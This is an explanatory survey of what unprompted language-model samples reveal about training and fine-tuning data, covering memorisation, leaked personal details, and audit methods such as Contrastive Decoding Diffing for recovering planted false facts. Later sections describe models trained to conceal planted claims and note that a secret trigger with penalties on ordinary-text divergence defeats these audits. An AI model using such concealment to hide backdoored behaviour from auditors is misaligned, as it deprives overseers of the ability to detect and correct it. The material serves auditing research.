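Removing duplicates reduced copying by a factor of 10 with one method and 14 with the other after one training pass, and by about 6 and 9 after two. The first method removed only 3% of the documents, and the second only 7% of the tokens. Much of the removed text was machine-written, such as flight advertisements that differed only in details like the places, the dates and the number of flights a week. One group of near-identical texts contained 250,933 documents.

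Kandpal and colleagues counted how often each sequence of 100 characters appeared in the training data and how often models generated it without a prompt. A sequence with ten copies in the data appeared about 1,000 times as often in the output as one with a single copy. Output frequency rose more than proportionally with the number of copies for every model they tested, and for different sequence lengths and sampling rules.

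They also sampled two of the same C4 models and found about 20 times less copied text after deduplication. The drop is larger than in the table, partly because they counted distinct passages of 400 characters instead of tokens. Since the models were the same, the result supports the earlier one but isn't an independent replication.

Kandpal and colleagues don't explain the steep relationship. Perhaps extra copies increase both factors in the formula for an unprompted copy. If ten copies make a model ten times as likely to begin a passage, and also much more likely to finish it correctly, the model will reproduce the passage much more than ten times as often.

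This affects estimates of the training data. For example, in a hypothetical collection of 10,000 passages, most are unique, but 100 of them, say advertisements, appear ten times each.

| | Unique passages | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct passages | 9,000 | 100 |
| Total copies in the training data | 9,000 (90%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Relative frequency of each passage in the output | 1 | 1,000 |
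| Relative number of copies in the output | 9,000 (8%) | 100,000 (92%) |

An investigator who treated the copied output as a representative sample would conclude that 92% of the collection was advertisements, when the true share is 10%.

A model may still have memorised repeated text even if its developer reports removing duplicates from the training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that deduplication cut the share of memorised sequences from 3.6% to 1.2% among those with fewer than 35 copies in the original data. It made no difference for sequences with more than about 100 copies, possibly because the software had missed some near-identical versions.

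Repeated training has a similar effect. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes through the data roughly tripled the number of copies in the output. If a developer trains a model on encyclopedia articles four times and web pages once, the articles will probably be over-represented among the copies by more than a factor of four.

### From copied passages to topic shares

Most of what a model writes isn't copied, so the effect of duplicated training text on copying doesn't apply directly to topics. A model can learn about cooking from a million different recipes and write a new one. Training loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches that of its training text, so in principle, ancestral sampling from a perfectly trained base model would produce each topic as often as it appears in the training documents.

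Even then, the investigator would be counting documents, while developers usually describe their data in tokens. Suppose 1% of a collection's documents are books of 100,000 tokens and the rest are web pages of 1,000 tokens. The books contain about half of the tokens, but only one unprompted sample in a hundred would begin like a book.

Kwon and Zou found that mathematics and programming were among the five most common categories in their samples from every model family. They say this may indicate that both subjects are well represented in the training data, and add that developers may favour them because so many benchmarks test them.

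Samples from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models are the hardest to interpret. In August 2025, Jack Morris published an analysis of 10 million texts that gpt-oss-20b generated from an empty prompt. Nearly all were mathematics, code or reasoning. At first, the samples seem to confirm OpenAI's description of the models' training data as focused on science and technology, coding and general knowledge.

But the samples contain very little of the general knowledge that OpenAI also lists. The opening text also affects what the samples contain. Mathematics and programming made up only about half of the GPT-OSS output that Kwon and Zou collected with their 36 short openings. The two analyses sorted the texts differently, so the difference between their results may be smaller than it looks.

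The rival explanation is that reinforcement learning changed the model's output distribution after the first stage of training. In this later stage, the model attempts problems and receives a reward for good answers. Mathematics and programming are convenient subjects because a program can check the answers. A model trained this way has learned to start working on a problem immediately, and when the prompt doesn't contain one, it may generate one.

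The samples alone can't separate the two explanations. Let s be the share of technical text in the original training data and w the factor by which later training multiplies the odds of technical text. The share in the output is then

share in output = w × s / (w × s + 1 − s)

If 95% of the output is technical, many combinations fit equally well.

| Technical share of the training data | Factor needed for 95% in the output |
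|---|---|
| 80% | 4.75 |
| 50% | 19 |
| 20% | 76 |
| 5% | 361 |

A change in the first few words may be enough to produce factors this large. If a model begins almost every text like the solution to a problem, the rest will usually be technical.

Reinforcement learning seems the better explanation for samples that are almost entirely technical, although a technical training collection probably contributed. Some evidence goes against this explanation, since training in reasoning barely changed Qwen3-235B's topics, but that comparison didn't include a base model. A direct test would compare gpt-oss-20b with its own base model, which OpenAI has not released.

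*Data Proportion Detection* (2024) addresses the general problem of estimating the mixture of a model's training data from its outputs. Drawing more samples reduces only the error due to chance. With 10 million independent samples, chance typically shifts an estimated share of 1% by about 0.003 percentage points. Labelling errors can be much larger. If a topic makes up 1% of the texts, and a labeller recognises 90% of those but also applies the label to 2% of the other texts, the estimate will be about 2.9%.

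An investigator could measure such errors on a model with public training data, such as OLMo 2, and use the results to correct the estimates for other models. The correction would be reliable only if the models were trained similarly, which is usually unknown for a closed model. Later fine-tuning would also add its own subjects to the samples.

### Personal details, real and invented

Copied text can include personal information. Among the 604 passages from GPT-2, 46 were non-news text that named individuals, and 32 contained contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses. One passage gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, telephone number and fax number. The person had published these details as the contact for a software project, but GPT-2 reproduced them in unrelated text.

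Some of this information came from a single document. Carlini and colleagues recovered the usernames of six people from an online chat that appeared on only one page of the training data. They also recovered a random 87-character string that appeared ten times on a single page, so removing duplicate pages wouldn't have removed the repetitions.

GPT-2 also combined true details into false statements. One sample described the real murder of a woman in 2013 but named a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the killer. Each detail may have come from the training data, but the accusation did not. A real name and a real event appearing in the same sample are therefore no evidence that any document connected them.

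The same difficulty arises with the social-media links that Kwon and Zou found in repetitive text. They estimate that personal account links or email addresses occurred at a rate of 0.78% for Llama and 0.35% for Qwen. Many of the links were invalid or invented, but one Llama sample contained links to Facebook and Instagram accounts that both worked in January 2026.

A working link doesn't prove that the model memorised it, since a made-up username can happen to belong to someone. A matched comparison would help here too. If a program generated usernames of the same length and style and hardly any of them existed, two working links in one text would probably not be a coincidence.

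One of DeepSeek's samples consisted of a mathematics question labelled "human" and a solution labelled "gpt", a format that people use to share conversations with ChatGPT. Kwon and Zou suggest that DeepSeek may have reproduced a real example from its training data, or may have learned the format and invented the conversation. The label "gpt" is consistent with both explanations. Finding the same question and solution in a public dataset from before the model's training would strongly support the first explanation, but failing to find them would not rule it out, because the training data are not public.

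## Finding what fine-tuning added

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller collection of text. This text can be easier to recover from samples than the original training data, because there is much less of it and it often concerns a single subject. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and publish the result without saying what the text contained. An auditor checking such a model for planted false claims can't ask about them without knowing their subject.

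General questions rarely reveal the subject of fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) tested this on 33 models fine-tuned for known purposes, such as planting false facts or teaching a model to give bad medical advice. An AI agent could send up to 50 prompts to both the fine-tuned model and the original before describing the fine-tuning, and a grader scored its description from 1 to 5. The agent scored at least 2, which required identifying the general subject or purpose, in 39% of cases. It scored at least 4, which required specific details, in 1%.

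The agent did much better with help from the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through both models and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then identified which tokens this difference makes more likely. They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote, which pushed its text towards the fine-tuning subject. With these clues and only five prompts, the agent scored at least 2 in 91% of cases and at least 4 in 30%. But ADL requires access to both models' internals.

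### Amplifying the difference between two models

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) introduced Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD), a method that needs only the models' output probabilities. It leaves out the chat template, which would steer the model towards answering a user, and uses five openings: an empty prompt, "The", "In", "A" and "It". The fine-tuned model writes ten texts of up to 300 tokens from each opening, at temperature 1. Another language model reads all 50 texts and describes what the fine-tuning probably contained.

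The openings are vague so that many continuations are possible. Both models would almost certainly continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but the original model gives no subject a high probability after "The", so even a moderate change from fine-tuning can affect which subject comes up.

At every step, the program gives both models the same text so far and compares their probabilities for the next token. If p_ft(x) is the fine-tuned model's probability for token x and p_orig(x) is the original model's, the token's score is

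score(x) = (1 + β) × log p_ft(x) − β × log p_orig(x)

After converting the scores back to probabilities, the program draws each token with a chance proportional to

p_ft(x) × (p_ft(x) / p_orig(x))^β

The weight β sets how strongly the program favours tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. At β = 0, the original model has no influence. The default is β = 1.

A plausibility cut-off removes every token that doesn't satisfy

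p_ft(x) ≥ α × the highest p_ft of any token

with α = 0.1 by default. This is the same rule as min-p, applied to the fine-tuned model before any amplification.

Suppose someone fine-tuned a model on documents about cakes, and the opening is "The". The table shows two possible next tokens at β = 1. The fine-tuned model's most likely next token is "first".

| Token | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Weight after amplification | Share of the two before | Share of the two after |
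|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "first" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 83% | 14% |
| "cake" | 0.002 | 0.06 | 1.80 | 17% | 86% |

Both tokens pass the cut-off, which is 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03. If "cake" had a probability of 0.02, the program would discard it, no matter how unlikely it was in the original model.

The cut-off is there because amplification can also favour nonsense. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a meaningless token from one in 10 million to one in 10,000, a thousandfold increase, compared with thirtyfold for "cake". With β = 10 and no cut-off, the program would almost always choose the meaningless token.

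### Recovering planted facts

Brzozowski and colleagues tested CDD on some of the same models as Minder and colleagues. Other researchers had made these models by using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to write documents containing false claims on five subjects, then fine-tuning four assistant-trained models on each subject separately. The four were Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-32B, so there were 20 fine-tuned models in total.

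A description scored 2 if it identified only the subject, 3 if it also gave the central name or number, 4 if it gave two to four specific facts, and 5 if it gave five or more. The grader scored each description three times. The table's ADL averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Subject | Example of a planted claim | Models on which CDD averaged at least 4 | Average ADL score |
|---|---|---|---|
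| Cake baking | Professionals bake cakes at 450°F | 3 of 4 | 2.25 |
| Drug approval | An advisory committee voted 12–0 for the ALS drug Relyvrio | 4 of 4 | 2.75 |
| Programming | Reviewers were 94% more likely to skip code marked "ignore below" | 2 of 4 | 2.00 |
| Kansas referendum | Voters removed abortion protections by 52% to 48% | 4 of 4 | 2.33 |
| Roman concrete | The concrete absorbs methane from the air | 3 of 4 | 2.75 |

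CDD averaged at least 4 on 16 of the 20 pairs, while ADL averaged 2.42 overall. Brzozowski and colleagues say that CDD did better on 19 pairs, but their scores show a tie at 4 for Roman concrete on Qwen3-1.7B, so the number should be 18. CDD took 17 seconds on average for the three small models, compared with about 48 minutes for ADL.

Three of the four pairs below 4 involved Qwen3-32B. The worst was cake baking, where both methods scored only 1 or 2.

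The score also depends on which language model describes the samples. Qwen3.5-122B wrote and graded the original descriptions. When Brzozowski and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B write them instead, all 20 pairs averaged at least 4. The cake-baking average on Qwen3-32B rose to 4, although individual scores ranged from 1 to 5. So some of the low scores probably came from poor summaries of samples that did contain the planted facts. They don't report the same check for ADL, which might also have improved.

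Brzozowski and colleagues call this "verbatim" recovery, but the scoring requires exact names and numbers, not long copied passages. The samples also mix planted facts with other details. For cake baking on Qwen3-1.7B, the description listed a quarter cup each of vanilla, vinegar and olive oil, but only the vanilla amount is on the list of planted facts. The other amounts may come from the training documents, or the model may have made them up. An auditor without the list couldn't tell which amount was planted.

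The test's false alarm rate is also unknown, because Brzozowski and colleagues report no results for models without planted material. Sampling a model before and after harmless fine-tuning would show how often the language model that reads the samples describes a suspicious subject that isn't there.

CDD was also tried on fine-tuning data that wasn't designed to test auditing. Llama-3.2-1B was trained on four collections of reasoning problems, separately and mixed together, with and without worked solutions. The scoring was different here and rewarded identifying the kind of problem and the format of the answers. CDD scored 5 for all four separate collections without worked solutions and 4 for the mixture, while ADL never averaged above 2. The samples even contained invented words from the problems, such as "pexu" and "rukz".

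CDD did less well at revealing whether the training data contained worked solutions, succeeding in only two of five cases. These collections are still narrow, since each one repeats the same few question formats.

### How much the decoding rule matters

To see how much amplification contributes, Brzozowski and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models with different values of β and α. The table gives average scores over the five subjects.

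| β | Gemma-3-1B, no cut-off | Gemma-3-1B, α = 0.1 | Qwen3-32B, no cut-off | Qwen3-32B, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.84 | 3.71 | 3.13 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 4.31 | 3.96 | 3.49 |
| 2 | 3.02 | 4.44 | 4.36 | 4.11 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 4.49 | 3.27 | 3.62 |

The paper describes β = 0 as standard sampling from the fine-tuned model and reports scores of 3.71 for Gemma and 1.82 for Qwen with the default cut-off. It concludes that a large model's general knowledge hides the planted material until amplification reveals it.

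This overstates the role of amplification. Ordinary ancestral sampling from the fine-tuned Qwen, without the cut-off, scored 3.13, so the cut-off accounts for most of the difference between 1.82 and the default setting's 3.49. A large model can continue "The" in many ways, and the tokens that lead to the planted subject may each have less than a tenth of the top token's probability. Ancestral sampling draws such tokens in some of the 50 texts, but the cut-off always removes them. Stronger amplification can't restore them, and with α = 0.5, Qwen never scored above 1.87 at any β.

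For Gemma, the cut-off raised the score at β = 0 from 2.84 to 3.71. Small models are more likely to become incoherent over 300 tokens, and the planted subject probably took up so much of Gemma's distribution that the cut-off seldom removed it. Whether a cut-off helps or harms therefore depends on how likely the model already is to produce the planted material, which an auditor doesn't know beforehand.

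Amplification helped both models, raising Qwen's score from 3.13 to as much as 4.36 without a cut-off. But ancestral sampling needs neither the original model nor access to probabilities, and its score of 3.13 is well above the 2.07 that ADL averaged on the same model. An auditor who can get only text from a model, with no chat template, may therefore still learn a good deal.

The settings that gave Qwen its highest score, no cut-off and β = 2, worked poorly for Gemma, which scored 3.02. An auditor doesn't know the facts in advance and can't use them to choose settings, so it makes sense to try several settings and read all the samples.

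### The invented Dr. Elena Rodriguez

The samples also mentioned a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, whom nobody had meant to plant. She appeared in texts on all five subjects, variously as a baking researcher, the chair of a drug committee, a chief technology officer, a political researcher and a chemist. Brzozowski and colleagues searched the training documents and found her there too. Claude Sonnet had apparently invented the same expert repeatedly while writing those documents, even though their subjects were unrelated.

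The table compares her share of the training documents with her share of 200 samples per subject, 50 from each model.

| Subject | Training documents | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Programming | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas referendum | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

Brzozowski and colleagues call the rates for the top four subjects broadly proportional, which somewhat overstates the match. Rodriguez appears in more documents about Roman concrete than about the Kansas referendum, but in only about half as many samples. One likely reason is that the researchers had deliberately planted another expert, Dr. Marina Castelletti, in the concrete documents, and she appears in 98.9% of them. Rodriguez's share also varied widely between models, ranging from 5 to 40 of 50 samples on drug approval.

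Cake baking doesn't fit the pattern, since Rodriguez is about 98 times as common in the samples as in the documents. In an appendix, Brzozowski and colleagues offer an explanation based on how the documents were made. One model wrote the original documents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku then processed them in a step called augmentation. The published records don't show which version of Claude wrote the originals for each subject. If the versions differed, Rodriguez may have entered the cake-baking data mainly during augmentation, and a search of the raw documents would have missed her. They say the published files aren't enough to verify this.

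Amplification may also have contributed, because it favours any name that fine-tuning made much more likely, even one that is still fairly rare. Counting Rodriguez in samples with β = 0 would test this. Retraining a model on exactly the searched documents would show whether they are enough to make it produce the name. Until someone does this, the 49% figure for Rodriguez can't be used to estimate her share of the training data.

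The other four subjects are still good evidence that the fine-tuned models picked up a habit of the model that wrote the documents. Smaller signs included the figure 47%, which appeared in samples on three unrelated subjects. For 6 of the 20 pairs, the language model that read the samples concluded without being asked that the training documents were synthetic or invented, often because one person held so many incompatible jobs.

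Such names might help identify the model that wrote a set of training documents. In *The Ghost Couple* (2026), a companion paper, Brzozowski and Chung report that Claude models tend to invent an Elena Vasquez and a Marcus Chen, while GPT models favour an Elara Voss. The names also change between versions. When they prompted Claude Opus 4 directly, 17% of its answers contained Rodriguez and 30% contained Vasquez. The names will probably become weaker evidence over time, because they are spreading across the web and may end up in any developer's training data.

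### When the traces are weaker

Each planted-fact model had learned from documents on a single subject, which makes the fine-tuning unusually easy to detect. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by always favouring cakes, even in texts about something else. When the researchers cancelled this bias in three models, all three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

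Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data removes much of the trace. Minder and colleagues started with 40,000 planted documents, and adding 4,000 ordinary ones weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average score never exceeded 2. Some models also learned the planted facts less well, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to hide such facts. Broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant left little or no readable trace.

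Brzozowski and colleagues did not test CDD on models diluted with ordinary text, but the formula suggests that dilution would make it less effective too. If dilution left "cake" with a probability of 0.004, twice its value in the original model, the cut-off of 0.03 would remove it. Without the cut-off, its weight at β = 1 would be 0.008, compared with 0.30 for "first".

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to amplified sampling in general. If the relevant tokens are very unlikely, the amplification needed to draw them may make the text incoherent. Their method runs both models over the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts instead of generating text. It lists the 100 tokens that fine-tuning raised the most at each position, then counts how often each token is listed, so small increases can add up over the 30,000 positions.

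On cake-baking models, this method gave more relevant tokens than ADL at every dilution tested, up to two ordinary documents for each planted one. Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false claims about what earns high scores from reward models, which grade an assistant's answers during training. The researchers who built this version had also trained it to conceal the claims. A single pass over web text produced tokens related to at least a third of them.

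A list of tokens reveals much less than a sample. "Chocolate" was near the top because of a claim that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate in them, which a reader couldn't infer from the word alone. Kocher and colleagues already had the list of claims when they matched tokens to it. The tokens are most useful to an auditor without that list as subjects for further questions.

The choice of text also affects the results, much as the choice of opening does in sampling. Multilingual text produced colour words, which relate to a claim about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems produced "odds".

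A developer can also train a model to hide what it has learned. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found that Diff Mining and ADL often fail if training penalises the fine-tuned model for differing from the original on ordinary text, so that the new behaviour appears only after a secret trigger. They did not test CDD, but it would very likely fail for the same reason. When the two models give the same probabilities, the ratio of those probabilities is 1, so amplifying it changes nothing.

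### What the auditor needs access to

CDD needs the original model and the full next-token probabilities of both models, so it doesn't work with a service that returns only text or the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) first looks for the task that an attacker has tampered with. This stage needs only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but the auditor has to supply a list of candidate tasks that includes the right one. An auditor who uses vague openings doesn't need such a list.

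An auditor may also have only an older version of the original model. Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned assistant models with base models, so the difference also included all the assistant training, and they could still identify the planted subjects about as well. They used ADL and undiluted documents, and nobody seems to have tried this with CDD.

Sampling without a topic also helps auditors find out whose data a model was fine-tuned on. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) warns that an auditor who prompts a model with passages from their own data may get similar text back even if the model never saw that data, and so wrongly accuse its developer. It proposes starting with generic prompts, then varying them to cover more of what the model writes.

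*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) amplifies in the opposite direction, away from the fine-tuned model and past the original. The aim is to make failures that fine-tuning suppressed common enough to observe, so that researchers can estimate how often they still occur in the fine-tuned model.

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of CDD. A useful replication would include models with no planted facts, models whose fine-tuning data was diluted with ordinary text, and human readers who don't know what the researchers planted.

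## Why generation frequency is not belief

Researchers sometimes call the statements a model produces its beliefs, as Ghosh and colleagues do with the triples from GPT-4.1. The word seems most natural when a claim recurs in unprompted samples. The reasoning is that the model writes the claim often, so it must give the claim a high probability. That probability is supposed to be high because the claim was common in the training text, and the claim is supposed to have been common there because it describes something common in the world. The conclusion drawn is that the model holds the claim true.

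A language model's samples can differ from its training text, and that text can differ from the world. Even if all three matched perfectly, generation frequency wouldn't show what the model believes, because the model computes the probability that certain words come next, not the probability that they are true. "Once upon a time there was a king" is a likely way for a text to begin, whether or not the king existed.

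### One claim in many wordings

A sample contains particular words, but a claim can take many forms. If no text contains more than one of them, the share of texts that make the claim is

P(claim) = P(wording 1) + P(wording 2) + P(wording 3) + …

Suppose 2% of a model's texts contain a proverb that has only one wording, and 6% contain a fact about the weather that has 20 equally likely wordings. Each wording of the fact then appears in 0.3% of texts. An investigator who counts exact sentences will find the proverb almost seven times as often as any single wording of the fact, even though three times as many texts contain the fact.

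*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes how, when a model scores the options in a multiple-choice question, an option loses probability to synonyms that aren't on the list, so the most probable option isn't always the one that best fits the question. The paper corrects for this by dividing each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral opening, which removes the advantage of phrases that are common everywhere. This correction doesn't work for unprompted samples, because there is no question to compare with the neutral opening.

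Merging different wordings recovers some of the split probability, but it can also overcount, because a text may mention a claim to deny it or give it to a character in a story. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) describes a similar mistake by Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text. Knext extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. The second claim could have come from a sentence that denied it or from a fanciful text.

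### Falling back on common tokens

How common a token is in ordinary text also affects a model's choice, especially when the model has little context. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that they could split a model's next-token probabilities into two factors:

P(token | context) ∝ (frequency of the token in text)^λ × (support from the context)

The exponent λ measures how much a token's raw frequency affects the model's output. Suppose two tokens fit the context equally well, but one is 100 times as common in text. At λ = 1, the model is 100 times as likely to generate the common one. At λ = 0.5 it is 10 times as likely, and at λ = 0 both are equally likely.

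In Llama models, λ was high at the start of a Wikipedia passage and fell as the passage went on. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the tokens, and it jumped again when they switched to a different article halfway through. So λ depends on how informative the context is, not only on its length. Unprompted samples begin with almost no context, so their first tokens, which often settle the subject, probably depend more on raw frequency than later ones do.

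A model's most likely next token can lead to a wrong answer even when the model is able to work out the right one. In a math problem about sharing cookies at a birthday party, the most likely next token for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after "There are 4 friends" was a comma. The model then left the host out of its count and gave the wrong answer. The token "invited", which led to the right answer, had a probability of 16%. When Liu and colleagues reduced the influence of token frequency, "invited" became the most likely token and the model solved the problem.

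On 1,536 such problems, the best setting removed 14.3% of this model's errors. The evidence for other models is weaker. All nine models in a wider test improved at their best setting, but picking the best of several settings tends to produce a small gain by chance, and only two of the gains were statistically significant.

### What later training does to the frequencies

A model's probabilities can differ from the frequencies in its training text. Duplicate documents make some passages far too common in the output. A made-up person, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, appeared in 49% of samples about cake baking but in only 0.5% of the documents searched. Assistant training distorts the probabilities more generally by concentrating them on a few answers.

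In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, once per call. At temperature 1, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. There is no fact about which number is random, so the model's frequent choice of 42 can't be a belief about such a fact.

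To see where this comes from, Jang and colleagues compared base models with their assistant-trained versions on five target distributions. They measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move for the answers to match the target. The table gives averages over the five targets.

| Model | Base version | Assistant-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
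| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

OLMo 2's developers published the model after every stage of its later training, and the distance grew at each one. More training alone doesn't seem to be the cause. Qwen2.5-Coder continued the base model's training on trillions of non-instruction tokens and scored 0.17, slightly better than the base model.

GPT-4o could describe the target distributions almost perfectly in a single answer, but this proves little because the instructions had stated them. A test on 100 questions from US opinion surveys is more informative. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question in the roles of 100 different people, and the combined answers had a distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. When they asked the model to estimate how the public had answered, the distance was 0.22.

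Counting GPT-4o's answers was a less accurate way to find out what it could report about public opinion than asking it directly. But direct questions can also give wrong results, as ChatGPT's answer about Chinese and Canadian entities did.

### What people bother to write down

Even a model that generated statements exactly as often as they appear in its training text would give a distorted picture of the world, because people rarely write down what everyone already knows and write a lot about what is unusual or important to them. Gordon and Van Durme call this mismatch between text and reality reporting bias.

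"Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition" uses phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text to show that how often people write about something can differ from how often it happens. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". Knext, a system that extracts general knowledge from text, extracted the claim that a person may have eyes about 935,000 times, but the claim that a person may have a spleen only 1,568 times.

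Traffic accidents show the size of the effect because mentions can be compared with official figures. The last column of the table gives the number of mentions per crash.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The web text also covers other years and countries, so only the contrast between the rows is meaningful. By this rough measure, an aeroplane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash.

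A language model could correct for some of this by combining indirect clues. Hardly anyone writes that people have two legs, but "Both my legs hurt" implies it. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested whether models make such corrections. They estimated from US statistics how often people do various things in a lifetime, then compared these figures with web text and with the scores that three models gave to the same actions. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

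D = Σ P(a) × log(P(a) / Q(a))

where P(a) is the real share of action a and Q(a) is its share according to the text or the model. It is 0 if the two match. The web text scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both 3.77, so all three models were further from reality than the text.

The models did better than the text on some ordinary actions, such as blinking and eating, but they exaggerated rare and dramatic ones. When BERT filled the gap in "The person ___", it gave "died" and "dies" a combined 22% of the probability. Shwartz and Choi suggest that this may come from Wikipedia's many articles about dead people. GPT-2 could also make an ordinary event sensational. Given a prompt in which a man turned on a tap, it produced one continuation in which his blood sprayed everywhere.

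Colours show the same bias. In the Wikipedia sentences that Shwartz and Choi collected, the most common colour word for "banana" was green, presumably because writers don't need to mention that a banana is yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that models' colour judgements followed text more closely than they followed human perception. On average, the models also amplified the bias, by about 5% for objects with one typical colour and 6% for objects with several.

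These are old models, and newer ones may be less biased. But a better model of text should also write about murder more often than breathing, because people do. A current assistant will almost certainly answer correctly if asked which happens more often. How often each appears in its stories and news reports reflects what people write about, so it can stay the same however much the model learns about the world.

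### Typical values and ideal values

Psychologists have found that the first example people think of reflects both what is common and what they consider good. When people are asked to name a number of hours of television a day, they tend to give a figure between the average and the amount they consider ideal. If models sample in the same way, their frequent answers may reflect what is considered good as well as what is common.

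Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, tested this with GPT-4. For each of 36 quantities, such as hours of television a day or parking tickets a year, they asked for the average, the ideal and the first number that came to mind. They then calculated where the last answer fell on a scale from the average, at 0, to the ideal, at 1:

position = (average − sample) / (average − ideal)

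At temperature 0, GPT-4 gave 3.5 hours of television as the average, 2 as the ideal and 2.5 as its spontaneous answer, which is about two-thirds of the way from the average to the ideal. At temperature 0.8, the spontaneous answer was on the ideal side of the average for 24 of the 36 quantities. Sivaprasad and colleagues consider this statistically significant evidence that values influence the samples (p = 0.033).

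A simpler explanation may be that GPT-4 tends to give small numbers. Its average spontaneous answer was between 2.4 and 4 for 25 of the 36 quantities. For example, it put average daily calories at 2,400 and the ideal at 2,000, but its spontaneous answer was 3.7. Most of these quantities have an ideal below the average, so any habit of giving small numbers looks like a preference for the ideal. A program that always answered 3 would fall on the ideal side of the average for 26 quantities, two more than GPT-4 did.

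A second experiment avoids this problem with an invented hobby called "glubbing". The prompt listed 100 examples of how many hours a week people spent on it, centred on 45 in one version. In some prompts, longer hours had better grades and the text praised the hobby's health benefits, while in others shorter hours had better grades. GPT-4 reported the average accurately, but its spontaneous answers shifted towards the hours with better grades. This is better evidence of a prescriptive influence, although GPT-4 may have treated the advice to glub as much as possible as a hint about which number to give.

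Both experiments used direct questions, so they don't measure how strong the effect is in unprompted text. They do show that a model's spontaneous answer can differ from its answer about what is typical.

### Law in GPT-OSS's samples

How often a model writes about a subject doesn't seem to measure how much it knows about it. Fewer than 64 of the GPT-OSS models' 32,000 samples concerned law, yet Kwon and Zou don't think these models are necessarily worse at law than other families.

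A language model that seldom generates legal text unprompted can still use what it learned about law when given a legal question, because the question makes legal text very likely.

The explanation is convincing, but the evidence for the example is weaker than it seems. Kwon and Zou give no benchmark scores, and the work they cite introduced the LegalBench benchmark in 2023, two years before GPT-OSS was released, so it can't include that model's scores. A proper test would compare each of the sixteen models' share of legal text with its legal score.

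### Frequent terms and real terms

Hong and You provide the most direct evidence from sampled concepts on whether a model repeats real things more often than invented ones. They searched court records for legal concepts from 21 models and found that an average of 27.8% were missing.

The correlation between a concept's frequency and its presence in the records ranged from −0.144 for Llama-3-Smaug to +0.294 for Granite-3.1-1B. Even at the highest correlation, frequency accounts for less than 9% of the variation in whether concepts appear in the records. Only Llama-3-Smaug and Llama-3-8B had negative correlations. Hong and You interpret these as a sign that even frequent concepts had become unreliable in the two models. However, with about 200 concepts per model, chance can easily produce correlations of up to 0.14 in either direction.

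Frequency may still be useful when its correlation with whether a concept is real is low, because correlation is badly suited to lists in which most concepts are rare. In a list of 200 concepts, for example, 190 might appear once and 10 might appear 400 times each. If 70% of the rare concepts and all ten frequent ones are real, the correlation is only 0.14. It would be more useful to report the share of real concepts separately for those that appear once, a few times and many times.

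Gordon and Van Durme describe an older study in which frequency was only a weak guide to whether people found a claim acceptable. People rated 480 claims extracted by the program Knext. They gave higher ratings to claims it had extracted more than once than to those it had extracted only once, but further repetition made almost no difference.

Differences between models were clearer. The five models that ranked highest on the law section of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, averaged 15.3% of concepts missing from the database, compared with 34.9% for the bottom five. More competent models thus tended to produce a smaller share of invented terms, but a model's most frequent terms aren't necessarily its most reliable.

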